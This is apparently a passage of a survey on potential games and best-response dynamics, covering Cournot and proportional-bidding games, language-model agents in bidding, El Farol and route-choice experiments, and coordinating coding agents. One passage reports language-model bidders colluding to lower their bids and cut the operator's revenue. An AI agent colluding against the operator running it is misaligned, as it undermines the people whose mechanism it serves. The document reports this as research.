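Recent work suggests that the commercial rules may protect the internet less than their wide use implies. Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BGP Vortex*, show that legitimate BGP options can cause persistent oscillation by letting one network change how another ranks a route. A network may then rank a customer's route below one from a peer or provider. Stöger (2026), in an article also titled *BGP Vortex*, reports that 21 of the 30 largest networks support these policies. The evidence comes from laboratory tests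 and modelling, not from an observed failure.

Some operators doubt that this would matter in practice. Beecher (2025), in *Re: mitigations for the BGP vortex attack*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, calls the scenario theoretically possible but highly implausible. In the same thread, *mitigations for the BGP vortex attack* (2025), an operator says that similar but non-malicious oscillations have occurred almost constantly for years. The operator gives no measurements, so it remains unclear how many of these oscillations arise from conflicting preferences.

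## Agents that choose how much of a shared capacity to take

Agents may choose how much of one resource to use, instead of picking from a finite list of servers, tools or routes as in the cases so far. For example, each agent may decide how many requests per second to send to a shared database. With continuous choices like this, even a game with an exact potential can lack the finite improvement property (FIP). But if the potential is bounded, agents that move one at a time and ignore tiny gains still stop eventually. In one recent experiment, language-model agents kept their amounts steady for several rounds without being at an equilibrium.

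### Potentials for continuous choices

Suppose each agent i chooses an amount xᵢ from an interval, and its payoff uᵢ is smooth (twice continuously differentiable). Monderer and Shapley proved that the game has an exact potential if and only if, for every pair of agents i and j and at every profile,

∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The left side measures how much agent i's benefit from taking slightly more would change if agent j also took slightly more. The right side measures the same effect with the agents swapped. Requiring the two sides to be equal is the four-step loop test from the first section, applied to very small changes. *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) also gives the condition for weighted potentials, in which the two sides must match after we multiply each agent's payoff by a fixed positive weight.

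The FIP fails because an agent can keep making smaller and smaller gains, like the agent in the first section that moved from 0 to 1/2 to 3/4 and so on. Monderer and Shapley therefore define the approximate finite improvement property: for every ε > 0, every sequence of single-agent moves in which each mover gains more than ε is finite. Every game with a bounded exact potential P has this property, because each such move raises P by more than ε. If P can rise by at most R, the agents make fewer than R/ε such moves.

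### Value that falls as total use rises

Suppose each unit of capacity is worth 12 − Q to its user, where Q is the total amount all agents take. An agent that takes q then receives (12 − Q)q. Economists call this the Cournot game, after Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

The cross-derivatives all equal −1, so the game has an exact potential:

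P = 12Q − Σᵢ qᵢ² − Σᵢ<ⱼ qᵢqⱼ.

The terms that contain qᵢ add up to agent i's payoff, so when agent i changes qᵢ, P changes by exactly as much as that payoff. If agents also have private costs that depend only on their own use, we subtract those costs from P. If crowding hurts some agents more than others, so that agent i receives (12 − kᵢQ)qᵢ, the game still has a weighted potential.

An agent's best response is to take half of the capacity the others leave, or (12 − the others' total)/2. Suppose three agents start at 0 and take turns in order.

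| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 moves | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 47.25 |
| After 6 moves | 3.75 | 3.38 | 2.44 | 53.33 |
| After 9 moves | 3.09 | 3.23 | 2.84 | 53.94 |

The agents approach the only equilibrium, where each takes 3 and P has its maximum of 54, but never reach it. An agent that moves a distance d to its best response gains d², so the gains shrink quickly. If the agents ignore gains of 0.01 or less, they stop after 12 moves, whereas the general bound allows almost 5,400.

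The equilibrium is wasteful. Each agent receives 9 there, but if each took only 2, each would receive 12.

If all three agents respond at once, they never approach the equilibrium. Each sees an unused resource and takes 6, expecting to receive 36. Total use rises to 18, each unit is worth −6, and each agent receives −36. Each agent's best response is now 0, so all three drop to 0 and the cycle repeats. P is 0 in both states.

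### Why larger groups overshoot

In 1960, the economist R. D. Theocharis showed that the number of agents decides whether simultaneous best responses converge in this game. Let D be the difference between total use and its equilibrium value. Each agent corrects for half of the others' combined deviation. When we add up these corrections, each agent's deviation counts n − 1 times, so the new total deviation is

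−((n − 1)/2) × D.

With two agents, the deviation changes sign and halves at every step. Agents that start at 0 take 6 each, then 3, 4.5 and 3.75, and converge to 4. With three agents, the deviation changes sign but keeps its size, so agents that start at 2 each alternate between 2 and 4. With four, it changes sign and grows by half at every step. If four agents start at 2 each, close to the equilibrium of 2.4, they move to 3, 1.5, 3.75, 0.375 and 5.44, and then alternate between 0 and 6.

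Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz write in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that Tord Palander had already made this argument in the 1930s. They study what happens once agents reach the lower limit of zero. They prove that if there are five or more agents with equal costs, play ends in the cycle between zero and the maximum unless total use starts at exactly its equilibrium value. Unequal costs can prevent this. In one of their examples, three of four agents have costs so high that they soon drop out for good, and the fourth settles.

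Agents can also avoid overshooting by moving only part of the way to their best response, which works much like inertia in the choice of servers. If all n agents simultaneously move a fraction k of the way, each step multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by 1 − k(n + 1)/2, so play converges when k is below 4/(n + 1). Three agents that start at 0 and move halfway reach the equilibrium in one step. Ten agents must move less than about 36% of the way to converge.

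Weaker competition also helps simultaneous best responses converge. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2014), in *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly*, analyse firms whose products are only partial substitutes. The equivalent for shared capacity is that another agent's use lowers the value of a unit to an agent by a fraction f of what the agent's own use does. With n agents, simultaneous best responses converge if f is below 2/(n − 1), so with five agents f must be below one half.

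### Dividing capacity in proportion to bids

An operator can also let agents bid for capacity. In a mechanism that Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, each agent submits a payment and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all payments. If all the capacity is worth Vᵢ to agent i, and value is proportional to the share received, an agent that bids wᵢ out of a total of W has the payoff

uᵢ = Vᵢwᵢ/W − wᵢ.

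Kelly's original analysis assumes that agents take the price of capacity as given. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study agents that know their own bids affect the price. They present Hajek and Gopalakrishnan's proof that two or more such agents have exactly one equilibrium if their valuations are smooth, increasing and concave. They also prove that, at this equilibrium, the total value of the capacity to the agents is at least 3/4 of the maximum. Payments don't count as a loss here, because the operator receives them.

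To test for an exact potential, let agent 1 bid x and agent 2 bid y. The cross-derivatives are

- V₁(x − y)/(x + y)³ for agent 1;
- V₂(y − x)/(x + y)³ for agent 2.

The cross-derivatives of the two agents' payoffs have opposite signs whenever the bids differ, so the game has no exact or weighted potential. When its rival bids more, the larger bidder wants to raise its own bid to defend its share, while the smaller bidder wants to lower its bid because capacity has become too expensive.

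### A cycle around the equilibrium

When valuations differ, the game has no generalised ordinal potential either. Ewerhart proves that a game cannot have one if two agents' best responses to each other slope in opposite directions at an equilibrium of this kind, because small profitable moves can then circle the equilibrium.

For example, suppose the capacity is worth 12 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2. At equilibrium, agent 1 bids 2.25 and agent 2 bids 0.75. Each cell in the table gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's, for bids slightly above and below these.

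| | Agent 2 bids 0.5 | Agent 2 bids 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 bids 2 | 7.60, 0.30 | 6.00, 0.33 |
| Agent 1 bids 2.5 | 7.50, 0.17 | 6.07, 0.14 |

From the top left cell, agent 2 raises its bid, agent 1 raises its own, agent 2 lowers its bid, and agent 1 lowers its own. Each agent gains from its own move. If the system accepted bids only in steps of 0.5, agents that changed their bids one step at a time could repeat this cycle forever.

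Agents that always make their best response do better when they can choose any amount. If agent 2 starts by bidding 0.5, agent 1 bids 1.95. Agent 2 then bids 0.84, agent 1 bids 2.34, agent 2 bids 0.72, and the bids approach the equilibrium.

### What a best-response potential restores

When all agents value the capacity equally, the game is a lottery contest, in which each agent's chance of a prize equals its share of all spending. Ewerhart (2017), in *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game*, shows that it has a best-response potential. This is a function of the profile that, for any fixed choices by the others, is highest exactly where the mover's payoff is highest. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, use a similar function. If the prize is worth 1, we can write it as

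B = Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼ − W³/3.

We can check this by differentiating. B and agent i's payoff both stop rising with wᵢ when W² equals the total of the others' bids.

Each best response that changes a bid therefore raises B, so one-at-a-time best responses can't cycle. Ghosh and Goldberg prove that they converge to the equilibrium, where each of n agents bids (n − 1)/n². If the agent that moves is chosen at random, the number of moves needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as n log n.

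B may fall when an agent makes a profitable move that isn't its best response. Suppose one agent bids 0.25 and another raises its bid from 0 to 0.7. The second agent's payoff rises from 0 to 0.04, but B falls from −0.005 to −0.111.

Another function covers such moves when all bids are positive. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) points out that a contest of this kind is a Cournot game with a different price curve. Here each unit of bid brings its owner a net 1/W − 1. Monderer and Shapley showed that if all agents receive the same value per unit, the product of that value and everyone's amounts is an ordinal potential. So w₁w₂…wₙ(1/W − 1) rises with every profitable move. If any agent bids nothing, the product is zero and doesn't change when the others move.

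Neither function works when agents have different valuations, and Ghosh and Goldberg show that even best responses can then cycle. An agent facing no other bids has no best response, because any positive bid wins everything and a smaller one is always cheaper, so they assume it makes a fixed small bid. Suppose this bid is 1/4, and the capacity is worth 1 to the weak agent and 6.25 to the strong one.

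1. The strong agent bids 1/4 and the weak agent nothing. The weak agent enters with a bid of 1/4.
2. The strong agent raises its bid to 1.
3. The weak agent can no longer gain by bidding, so it drops out.
4. The strong agent cuts its bid to 1/4, and the cycle restarts.

Ghosh and Goldberg construct similar cycles for certain arbitrarily small fixed bids. Their simulations converged when the stronger agent's valuation was less than 6.25 times the weaker agent's.

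Best-response potentials don't guarantee that agents settle when their moves overlap. When n equal agents all best-respond at once, each round multiplies a small deviation of total bids from equilibrium by about −(n − 2)/2. Two or three agents therefore settle if they start close enough to equilibrium, four are a borderline case, and five or more move away from it.

### Language-model agents in both games

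In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language-model agents play the Cournot game and the bidding game. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions and could not talk to one another. In each round, a coordinator collected all their choices before announcing the result, so their moves always overlapped.

Behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round played best responses and reached the equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. By the calculations above, larger groups would not reach it if all agents played exact best responses at the same moment. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over a stated number of rounds changed their choices slowly, and their behaviour depended on where they started. When the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, play became unstable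 and varied between models.

Agents in the bidding game also read a prompt that encouraged cooperation. It explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would pay less. It also included advice to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. Two agents that each valued the capacity at 2 began at the equilibrium, where each bid 0.5 and received a payoff of 0.5. One then lowered its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder's payoff rose to 0.57 although its share shrank, and it kept bidding 0.1 to invite the other to follow. If both bid 0.1, each would receive 0.9. Over three trials of ten rounds, the agents approached the highest joint payoff.

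Such bids are far from equilibrium. If both agents bid 0.1, either could raise its payoff from 0.9 to about 1.21 by bidding 0.35. The operator would also object to what Yao and colleagues call cooperation. From the operator's side, the bidders are colluding, and its revenue would fall from 1 to 0.2 while the capacity was divided as before.

In the Cournot game, two agents each received (15 − Q)q, where q was the agent's own use and Q was their combined use. They started at the equilibrium of 5 each. Agent 1 cut its use to 4 in round 2 and then to 3.75. Agent 2 followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75, which gives the highest total payoff. Each agent's payoff had risen from 25 to 28.1, but the exact potential had fallen from 75 to 70.3, which could not have happened if the agents had made only self-interested moves, one at a time.

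Agents in larger groups also learned to cooperate if they could see each other's choices. If they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its best response. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents care about fairness. But an agent that sees only the total also can't tell who has taken too much, which makes it harder to reward or punish anyone.

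### How the agents reasoned from round to round

Yao and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found frequent appeals to fairness. They model an agent as maximising the sum of three terms:

- its own payoff;
- θ times its estimate of the others' payoffs;
- a penalty, with weight γ, for the squared differences between its own choice and the others'.

The agents don't know each other's valuations, so each assumes that the others' match its own. θ falls as the last round approaches and drops sharply when another agent takes more than its cooperative share. The penalty weight γ rises after such a breach and falls once the offender makes amends. It drops to zero in the last round, or when matching the others would lower an agent's payoff too much.

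In the two-agent Cournot game, agents with equal θ would settle at 15/(3 + θ) each, which is 5 when θ = 0 and 3.75 when θ = 1. To test how agents react to a breach, the researchers made one agent take 5.625 in round 6. The other responded with 5, more than the 4.69 that would have maximised its own payoff. When the first agent cut its use to 2.5 in the next round, the other returned to 3.75. If the agents' valuations differed only a little, they still took similar amounts, but above a certain gap they switched abruptly to selfish best responses.

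The model describes these runs but is not a strong test of why the agents cooperated. Each choice gives one equation for two unknown weights, so calculating one weight requires assuming a value for the other. The cooperative prompt also contained much of the strategy that the agents then used.

The model does explain how both weights could affect whether the agents settle. If θ = 1 and γ = 0, both agents care only about the total payoff, and any split of 7.5 units is equally good. When both respond at once, each corrects the whole error by itself, so two agents that start at 5 units each alternate between 2.5 and 5. Any positive γ shrinks the swings until the agents settle at 3.75 units each.

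### Settling away from equilibrium

Agents that stay at 3.75 each have settled, but not at an equilibrium of the one-round game, because either could take 5.625 and receive 31.6 instead of 28.1. The prospect of future rounds can deter this. If taking more would return both agents to 5 each permanently, the agent that did so would gain 3.5 once and lose 3.1 in every later round. Neither agent then benefits from taking more as long as the chance of another round is always at least 9/17, or about 53%, so cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

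This explanation requires that the agents not know which round is last. If both know, neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. The language-model agents followed this logic only near the end. One raised its use to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round the other chose 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5.

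## Language-model agents in repeated games of access and routing

Researchers have also tested language-model agents on simpler choices, such as whether to request a limited resource or which of two roads to take. The main games below have exact potentials, so agents that moved one at a time, each for a strict gain, would eventually settle. But in the experiments all agents choose at once in every round, and many of their choices aren't better responses. Some groups switch back and forth together, some stay on a crowded road that any one agent would gain by leaving, and some end up close to equilibrium.

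### Requesting one unit of a limited resource

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied groups of N = 3 or 4 agents that share a resource with a capacity of C = 1 or 2 units per round. In each round, every agent either requests one unit or stays out. If A agents request, the payoffs are

- +1 for requesting and −1 for staying out if A ≤ C;
- −1 for requesting and +1 for staying out if A > C, when the resource is overloaded.

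The game is a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it isn't too crowded.

The 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds. The agents were given N, C, their own past results and the number of agents that had requested in each of the last 5 to 10 rounds. They couldn't communicate and weren't told that the others were language models. Each had one of six personality prompts: neutral, risk-averse, contrarian, trend-following, optimistic or pessimistic. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

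With N = 4 and C = 2, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents that each tossed a fair coin would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals, and they warn that model size may not explain the difference, because the runs also differed in their personality prompts and their method of adding randomness.

The 72.5% overload rate conflicts with another of their figures if both describe the same runs. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to request, so at that rate the average agent would contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents from the larger-model runs with N = 4 fall into a behavioural cluster whose members did so in only 21% of rounds on average.

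### Why overload can be an equilibrium

We can treat requesting and staying out as two resources. The payoff from requesting depends only on A, the number of agents that request. The payoff from staying out depends only on how many stay out, since that number determines A. The game is therefore a congestion game and has an exact potential. Suppose A agents are requesting and one more joins them.

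- If A < C, the newcomer's payoff rises from −1 to +1, so the potential rises by 2.
- If A = C, the newcomer receives −1 before and after, so the potential stays the same.
- If A > C, the newcomer's payoff falls from +1 to −1, so the potential falls by 2.

The potential is highest when C or C + 1 agents request, and these profiles are the only equilibria. With N = 4 and C = 2, six profiles have two requesters and four have three, so 10 of the 16 profiles are equilibria.

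If the same three agents request in every round, the resource is always overloaded, but none of them can gain by withdrawing, because only two requesters would then remain and staying out would also give a payoff of −1. The group does worse than with two requesters, because one agent wins per round instead of two.

A different payoff rule removes this equilibrium. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent that stays home always earns 1. An agent at the bar earns 10 if fewer than 70% of the group attend and −2 otherwise, so anyone in an overcrowded bar would gain by staying home. With ten agents, every equilibrium has six at the bar. Frequent overcrowding would be evidence that the agents are not at equilibrium.

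### What the overload rate leaves open

Under Mori and Johnson's rule, the overload rate alone doesn't show whether agents have settled. The table compares five patterns of play with N = 4 and C = 2.

| Pattern | Rounds with overload | Agents that switch per round | Rounds at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two always request | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same three always request | 100% | 0% | 100% |
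| Two pairs take turns to request | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All four request, then none, and so on | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Each agent tosses a coin | 31% | 50% | 62.5% |

An overload rate of 72.5% could arise without any switching, if the same three agents always requested in about three-quarters of the runs and the same two in the rest. It could also arise if each agent requested at random in 74% of rounds, in which case about 38% of agents would switch from one round to the next. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know each agent's switching rate, the number of requesters in each round, and whether the same profiles recur in the same order. Mori and Johnson don't report switching rates or repeated profiles. Some of their runs also flip each action with 15% probability, so at least one of four agents' actions would be flipped in 48% of rounds even if no agent changed its choice.

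In runs with N = 3 and C = 1, all three agents had the same personality prompt. Risk-averse agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The optimists requested about 90% of the time, an average of 2.7 requesters per round, so all three must have requested in at least about 70% of rounds. An equilibrium has at most two requesters, because when all three request, any one of them would have won by staying out. The optimists were therefore usually away from equilibrium, mostly because they repeated a losing choice rather than because they cycled.

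### Two identical roads

Route-choice experiments show switching more clearly. In *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), 16 agents chose between two identical routes every day for 100 days. A route with f users took 6 + 2f minutes. This is a congestion game, and at equilibrium each route has eight users and takes 22 minutes.

With GPT-4o agents, the average time on the first route was 22.3 minutes, which is consistent with equilibrium, but the standard deviation was 13.2 minutes. It would be 16 minutes if all the agents switched together every day, and 4 if each chose its route by coin toss. On the day before one recorded decision, all 16 agents took the same route. Agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Yi-medium and two sizes of Llama 3.1 had standard deviations between 4.7 and 6.2 minutes, slightly worse than coin tosses.

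*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports even stronger swings with a newer model and a larger group. Fifty GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two identical roads, each with a travel time that rises from about 20 minutes when nearly empty to 100 when all 50 agents use it. Each agent saw only its own road choices and travel times for the last five days. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the other. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road. From then on, nearly everyone switched every day. Across ten runs, 99% of agents switched each day, and the typical travel time was 96 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split.

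Like the two agents on servers A and B in the third section, these agents need to make different choices but reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that two copies of a model do well in games where they must match and badly where they must differ. Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't help, since it gives neither a reason to be the one that yields. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to pick different targets at the same time without exchanging messages. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, they never completed the task, even when one was publicly named leader and the other follower. They did better when they first predicted each other's choices.

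### Agents that stay on the crowded road

Prediction can also make things worse. In other runs, Ezaki and colleagues gave all 50 agents a daily traffic broadcast. It contained the previous day's travel times, a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, or that tip with a warning that many drivers might follow it and crowd the road.

| Broadcast | Agents that switch per round | Average share on the busier road | Typical travel time |
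|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times | 66% | 73% | 71 minutes |
| Tip | about 70% | 63% | 64 minutes |
| Tip and warning | 7% | 97% | 95 minutes |

With the warning, almost all the agents stayed on one road. When 47 agents are on it, each takes 95 minutes, but any one of them could take 26 by being the only one to switch. If agents switched one at a time, and only when it shortened their own trip, they would reach an even split after 22 moves. None of the ten groups moved away from the crowding in 100 rounds. Yao and colleagues also saw agents settle away from equilibrium, as the previous section described, but those agents earned more by doing so, whereas nearly all the agents here lose.

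Both kinds of failure have a simple explanation. An agent that reacts to yesterday's traffic takes the emptier road, and if all agents do this, the crowd moves back and forth. An agent that expects the others to switch stays on the crowded road, and if all agents reason this way, nobody leaves. In one run with the warning, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Ezaki and colleagues caution that these stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its choices.

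How much agents freeze depends on the model. With the warning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash switched less and took 3 to 5 minutes longer on average, but no group froze. GPT-5.4 mini also didn't freeze when it reasoned before answering, and its travel times fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, tested in September 2026 with its default reasoning, froze in all ten runs, including the five without the warning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent freezing. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to think one step ahead.

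The freeze ended as soon as the researchers replaced the tip and warning with yesterday's travel times. In the next round, 86% to 98% of agents changed roads, which moved the congestion to the other road. Travel times then gradually fell. Warning only some agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, travel time was 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when no agents were warned and 95 when all were. Warned and unwarned agents tend to make opposite choices, so they partly balance each other.

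### How the record of past rounds changes play

A language model's only record of earlier rounds is what its prompt contains. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) varied this record for 18 GPT-4o agents over 40 rounds on two road networks.

The first network has two routes. Each combines a congestible segment, which costs every user 10 points times the number of users, with a segment that costs a fixed 210 points. At equilibrium, nine agents take each route and pay 300 points each. The second network adds a free bridge, so that agents can use both congestible segments and avoid both fixed ones. A congestible segment never costs more than 180 points, so the bridge route is always the cheapest. At equilibrium, all 18 agents take it and pay 360 points each, 60 more than without the bridge. This effect is known as Braess's paradox.

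The games on both networks are congestion games, but the agents all chose at the same time, so best responses could keep moving the crowd between the two routes of the first network. In the second network, the bridge is the best response whatever the others do, so even agents that move simultaneously should all take it from the first round, and timing would not explain a failure to do so.

The record came in eight forms. It was either a full transcript of the agent's earlier exchanges or a summary, it gave either payoffs or regrets, and it covered either the agent's own choices or everyone's. Regret is how much higher the agent's payoff would have been with its best available choice. The table shows the average number of agents, out of 18, that took the bridge.

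| | Payoffs, everyone's choices | Payoffs, own choices | Regrets, everyone's choices | Regrets, own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 4.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary | 10.9 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Seeing their regrets brings the agents close to equilibrium because they then know whether a better response existed. An agent that sees only payoffs has to work this out itself. The agents that avoided the bridge were not necessarily worse off as a group, since they could have lost only 300 points each by ignoring it.

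In the first network, the quieter route carried about 40% of agents when they were given summaries but about 15% when they were given full transcripts. Summaries also reduced switching, as did withholding the other agents' choices. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with a full transcript react too strongly to the latest round.

Agents may also settle more easily when their experiences differ. In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, 85 agents, each representing 20 travellers, chose among five routes on a larger network. With all but one model, fewer than 20% of agents were switching routes each day by day 100. Almost no GPT-4o agents were switching, although GPT-4o had swung the most when there were two routes. The agents learned from the routes they had taken, so their memories diverged and they came to prefer different routes. The prompt and temperature also changed between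 the experiments, which may have contributed.

In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents all started on the route that was faster when empty, then quickly spread out until both routes took the same time. The agents had inertia built into their behaviour, which in theory also helps agents that move simultaneously to settle.

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, cite the endless switching in Wang and colleagues' two-route test as a reason not to let a language model control the size of each adjustment. In their method, one agent represents a whole group of travellers and keeps a probability for each route. The model only picks the routes to use more often, and a fixed rule then shifts the probabilities by a step that shrinks over time. Shrinking steps would stabilise almost any process, but the probabilities also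 came close to equilibrium on three test networks. When the model set the probabilities itself, they remained unstable.

### People in the same games

People usually spread themselves more evenly over the roads than these agents do. In the laboratory data that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, the standard deviation of travel time on two identical routes was 3.6 minutes, slightly less than coin tosses would produce. Goodyear and colleagues copied an experiment by Rapoport and colleagues (2009), in which 18 people played on the same two networks. On average, the people split almost exactly evenly between the two routes of the first network, and 14.8 of them took the bridge in the second. Agents given summaries of their own regrets were closer to equilibrium on the second network than the people were.

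Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people play their road game in groups of 20. Travel times averaged 62 minutes, whether the groups received the previous day's times or the tip and warning. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the previous day's times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning. The comparison is loose because the researchers ran the two studies at different times and paid the people for short journeys.

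Although the human groups stayed balanced, the people in them did not settle. About 46% switched after a slow day and 41% after a fast one. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it throughout the session, which may explain the balance, though the experiment didn't test this. The agents lacked this variety. Under the warning, 98 of 100 took the less crowded road less than 10% of the time.

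People also adapted to the agents. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, all of whom received the tip and warning, the people took the less crowded road 91% of the time and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. In groups of 5 agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes.

### Moves that aren't better responses

The finite improvement property (FIP) assumes that an agent moves only when doing so raises its own payoff. Language-model agents often move for other reasons, or stay put when they could gain by moving.

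- They explore. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked agents to consider less-used routes as well as familiar ones. Some agents left a route that had taken 30 minutes when the other had taken 90. People also sometimes leave the faster route.
- They follow others. One of Goodyear and colleagues' agents predicted that many drivers would move to a certain route, then chose that route itself. Mori and Johnson's trend-followers had a prompt that encouraged them to expect patterns to continue.
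- They want company. The agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) could talk to one another. As Mori and Johnson summarise the results, the agents formed social groups, wanted to go to the bar without being told to, and kept attendance slightly above its capacity.

Such agents might not settle even if they took turns. A lock would stop two agents from moving at once, but an agent might still explore, or stay on a crowded road because it expects others to leave. The agent would also need to know that nobody else can move until it has chosen.

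*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a more optimistic result. If agents update their beliefs about the others from experience, and their choices approach best responses to those beliefs, they eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, though the theorem doesn't rule out that this could take a very long time. Ezaki and colleagues' frozen agents passed up large gains for 100 rounds, so they were not behaving like best responders. Their prompts also covered only the last five days, which left them little experience to learn from.

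### Taking turns

Agents can also switch in every round because they are taking turns. If two pairs of agents alternate in Mori and Johnson's game with N = 4 and C = 2, play moves between the same two profiles forever. This is a cycle under the definition used here, but it is useful because the resource is never overloaded and every agent wins half the time.

Comparing total payoffs can't detect turn-taking. Four agents get two turns each whether they use a resource in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) therefore propose six measures of how closely play matches Perfect Alternation, their term for a regular rotation. They compare each score with the score of agents that choose at random.

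They tested the measures on agents that compete for a single prize. An agent that reaches it alone receives the full reward. If several tie, each receives a small share, but if all tie, they receive nothing. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards, and were not language models. Their total rewards were often more than 90% equal by a standard fairness measure. Yet they scored below random play on all six measures of alternation, by 34% to 74% on one and by up to 92% on another. Ten agents coordinated only as well as if about two of them had alternated perfectly.

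Turn-taking is hard partly because it requires restraint. If we treat each contest as a single simultaneous choice among three or more agents, an agent that waits for its turn could get a small share by joining in. It has to give up this share for a benefit that depends on the others doing the same later.

People sometimes manage to take turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which pairs of people competed repeatedly for the better of two rewards and received nothing if they chose the same one. Turn-taking was much more common when the players could watch each other move towards a reward before committing, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. Sun and Li cite a contrasting result by Akata and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rarely took turns in a repeated game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options.

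## Deployed AI agents sharing files, locks and rate limits

In the experiments so far, researchers set the payoffs and the agents usually chose in rounds. Deployed agents have instructions instead of payoffs, and each acts whenever it finishes its previous step. In two accounts from early 2026, groups of such agents writing code together blocked each other or duplicated work until engineers divided the work differently. Agents may also share a provider's rate limit, and badly timed retries can then keep a service overloaded.

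### Cursor's shared task file

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. In the first design, all agents had equal roles and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

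Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Others failed while holding it, tried to acquire it twice, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked correctly, twenty agents achieved only the throughput of two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, gives a figure of one to three.

If each agent holds the lock for a fraction f of its working time, the group can do at most as much work as 1/f unhindered agents. A limit of two or three agents therefore means that each holds the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

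Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This method, called optimistic concurrency control, also makes agents move one at a time, because every accepted claim is based on the current file. Agents don't wait, but they have to decide again if their write is rejected, which happens more often to slow agents. Suppose 19 other agents each write at random times, on average once every 20 minutes. An agent that takes one minute to decide succeeds 39% of the time, but one that takes ten minutes succeeds about once in 13,000 attempts. Lin doesn't report whether any agent was shut out in this way.

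The new method was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Work went on for long periods without progress. Cursor therefore gave the agents separate roles. In the final design, a planner breaks the project into tasks and can hand parts of the project to subplanners. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and reports to the planner that requested the task.

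Agents using this design spent about a week building a web browser, making about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour at their peak. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Cursor changed the agents' instructions along with the design, so the accounts don't show how much the new roles contributed.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

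In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. No agent directed the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git made the second choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes with the others'. These changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

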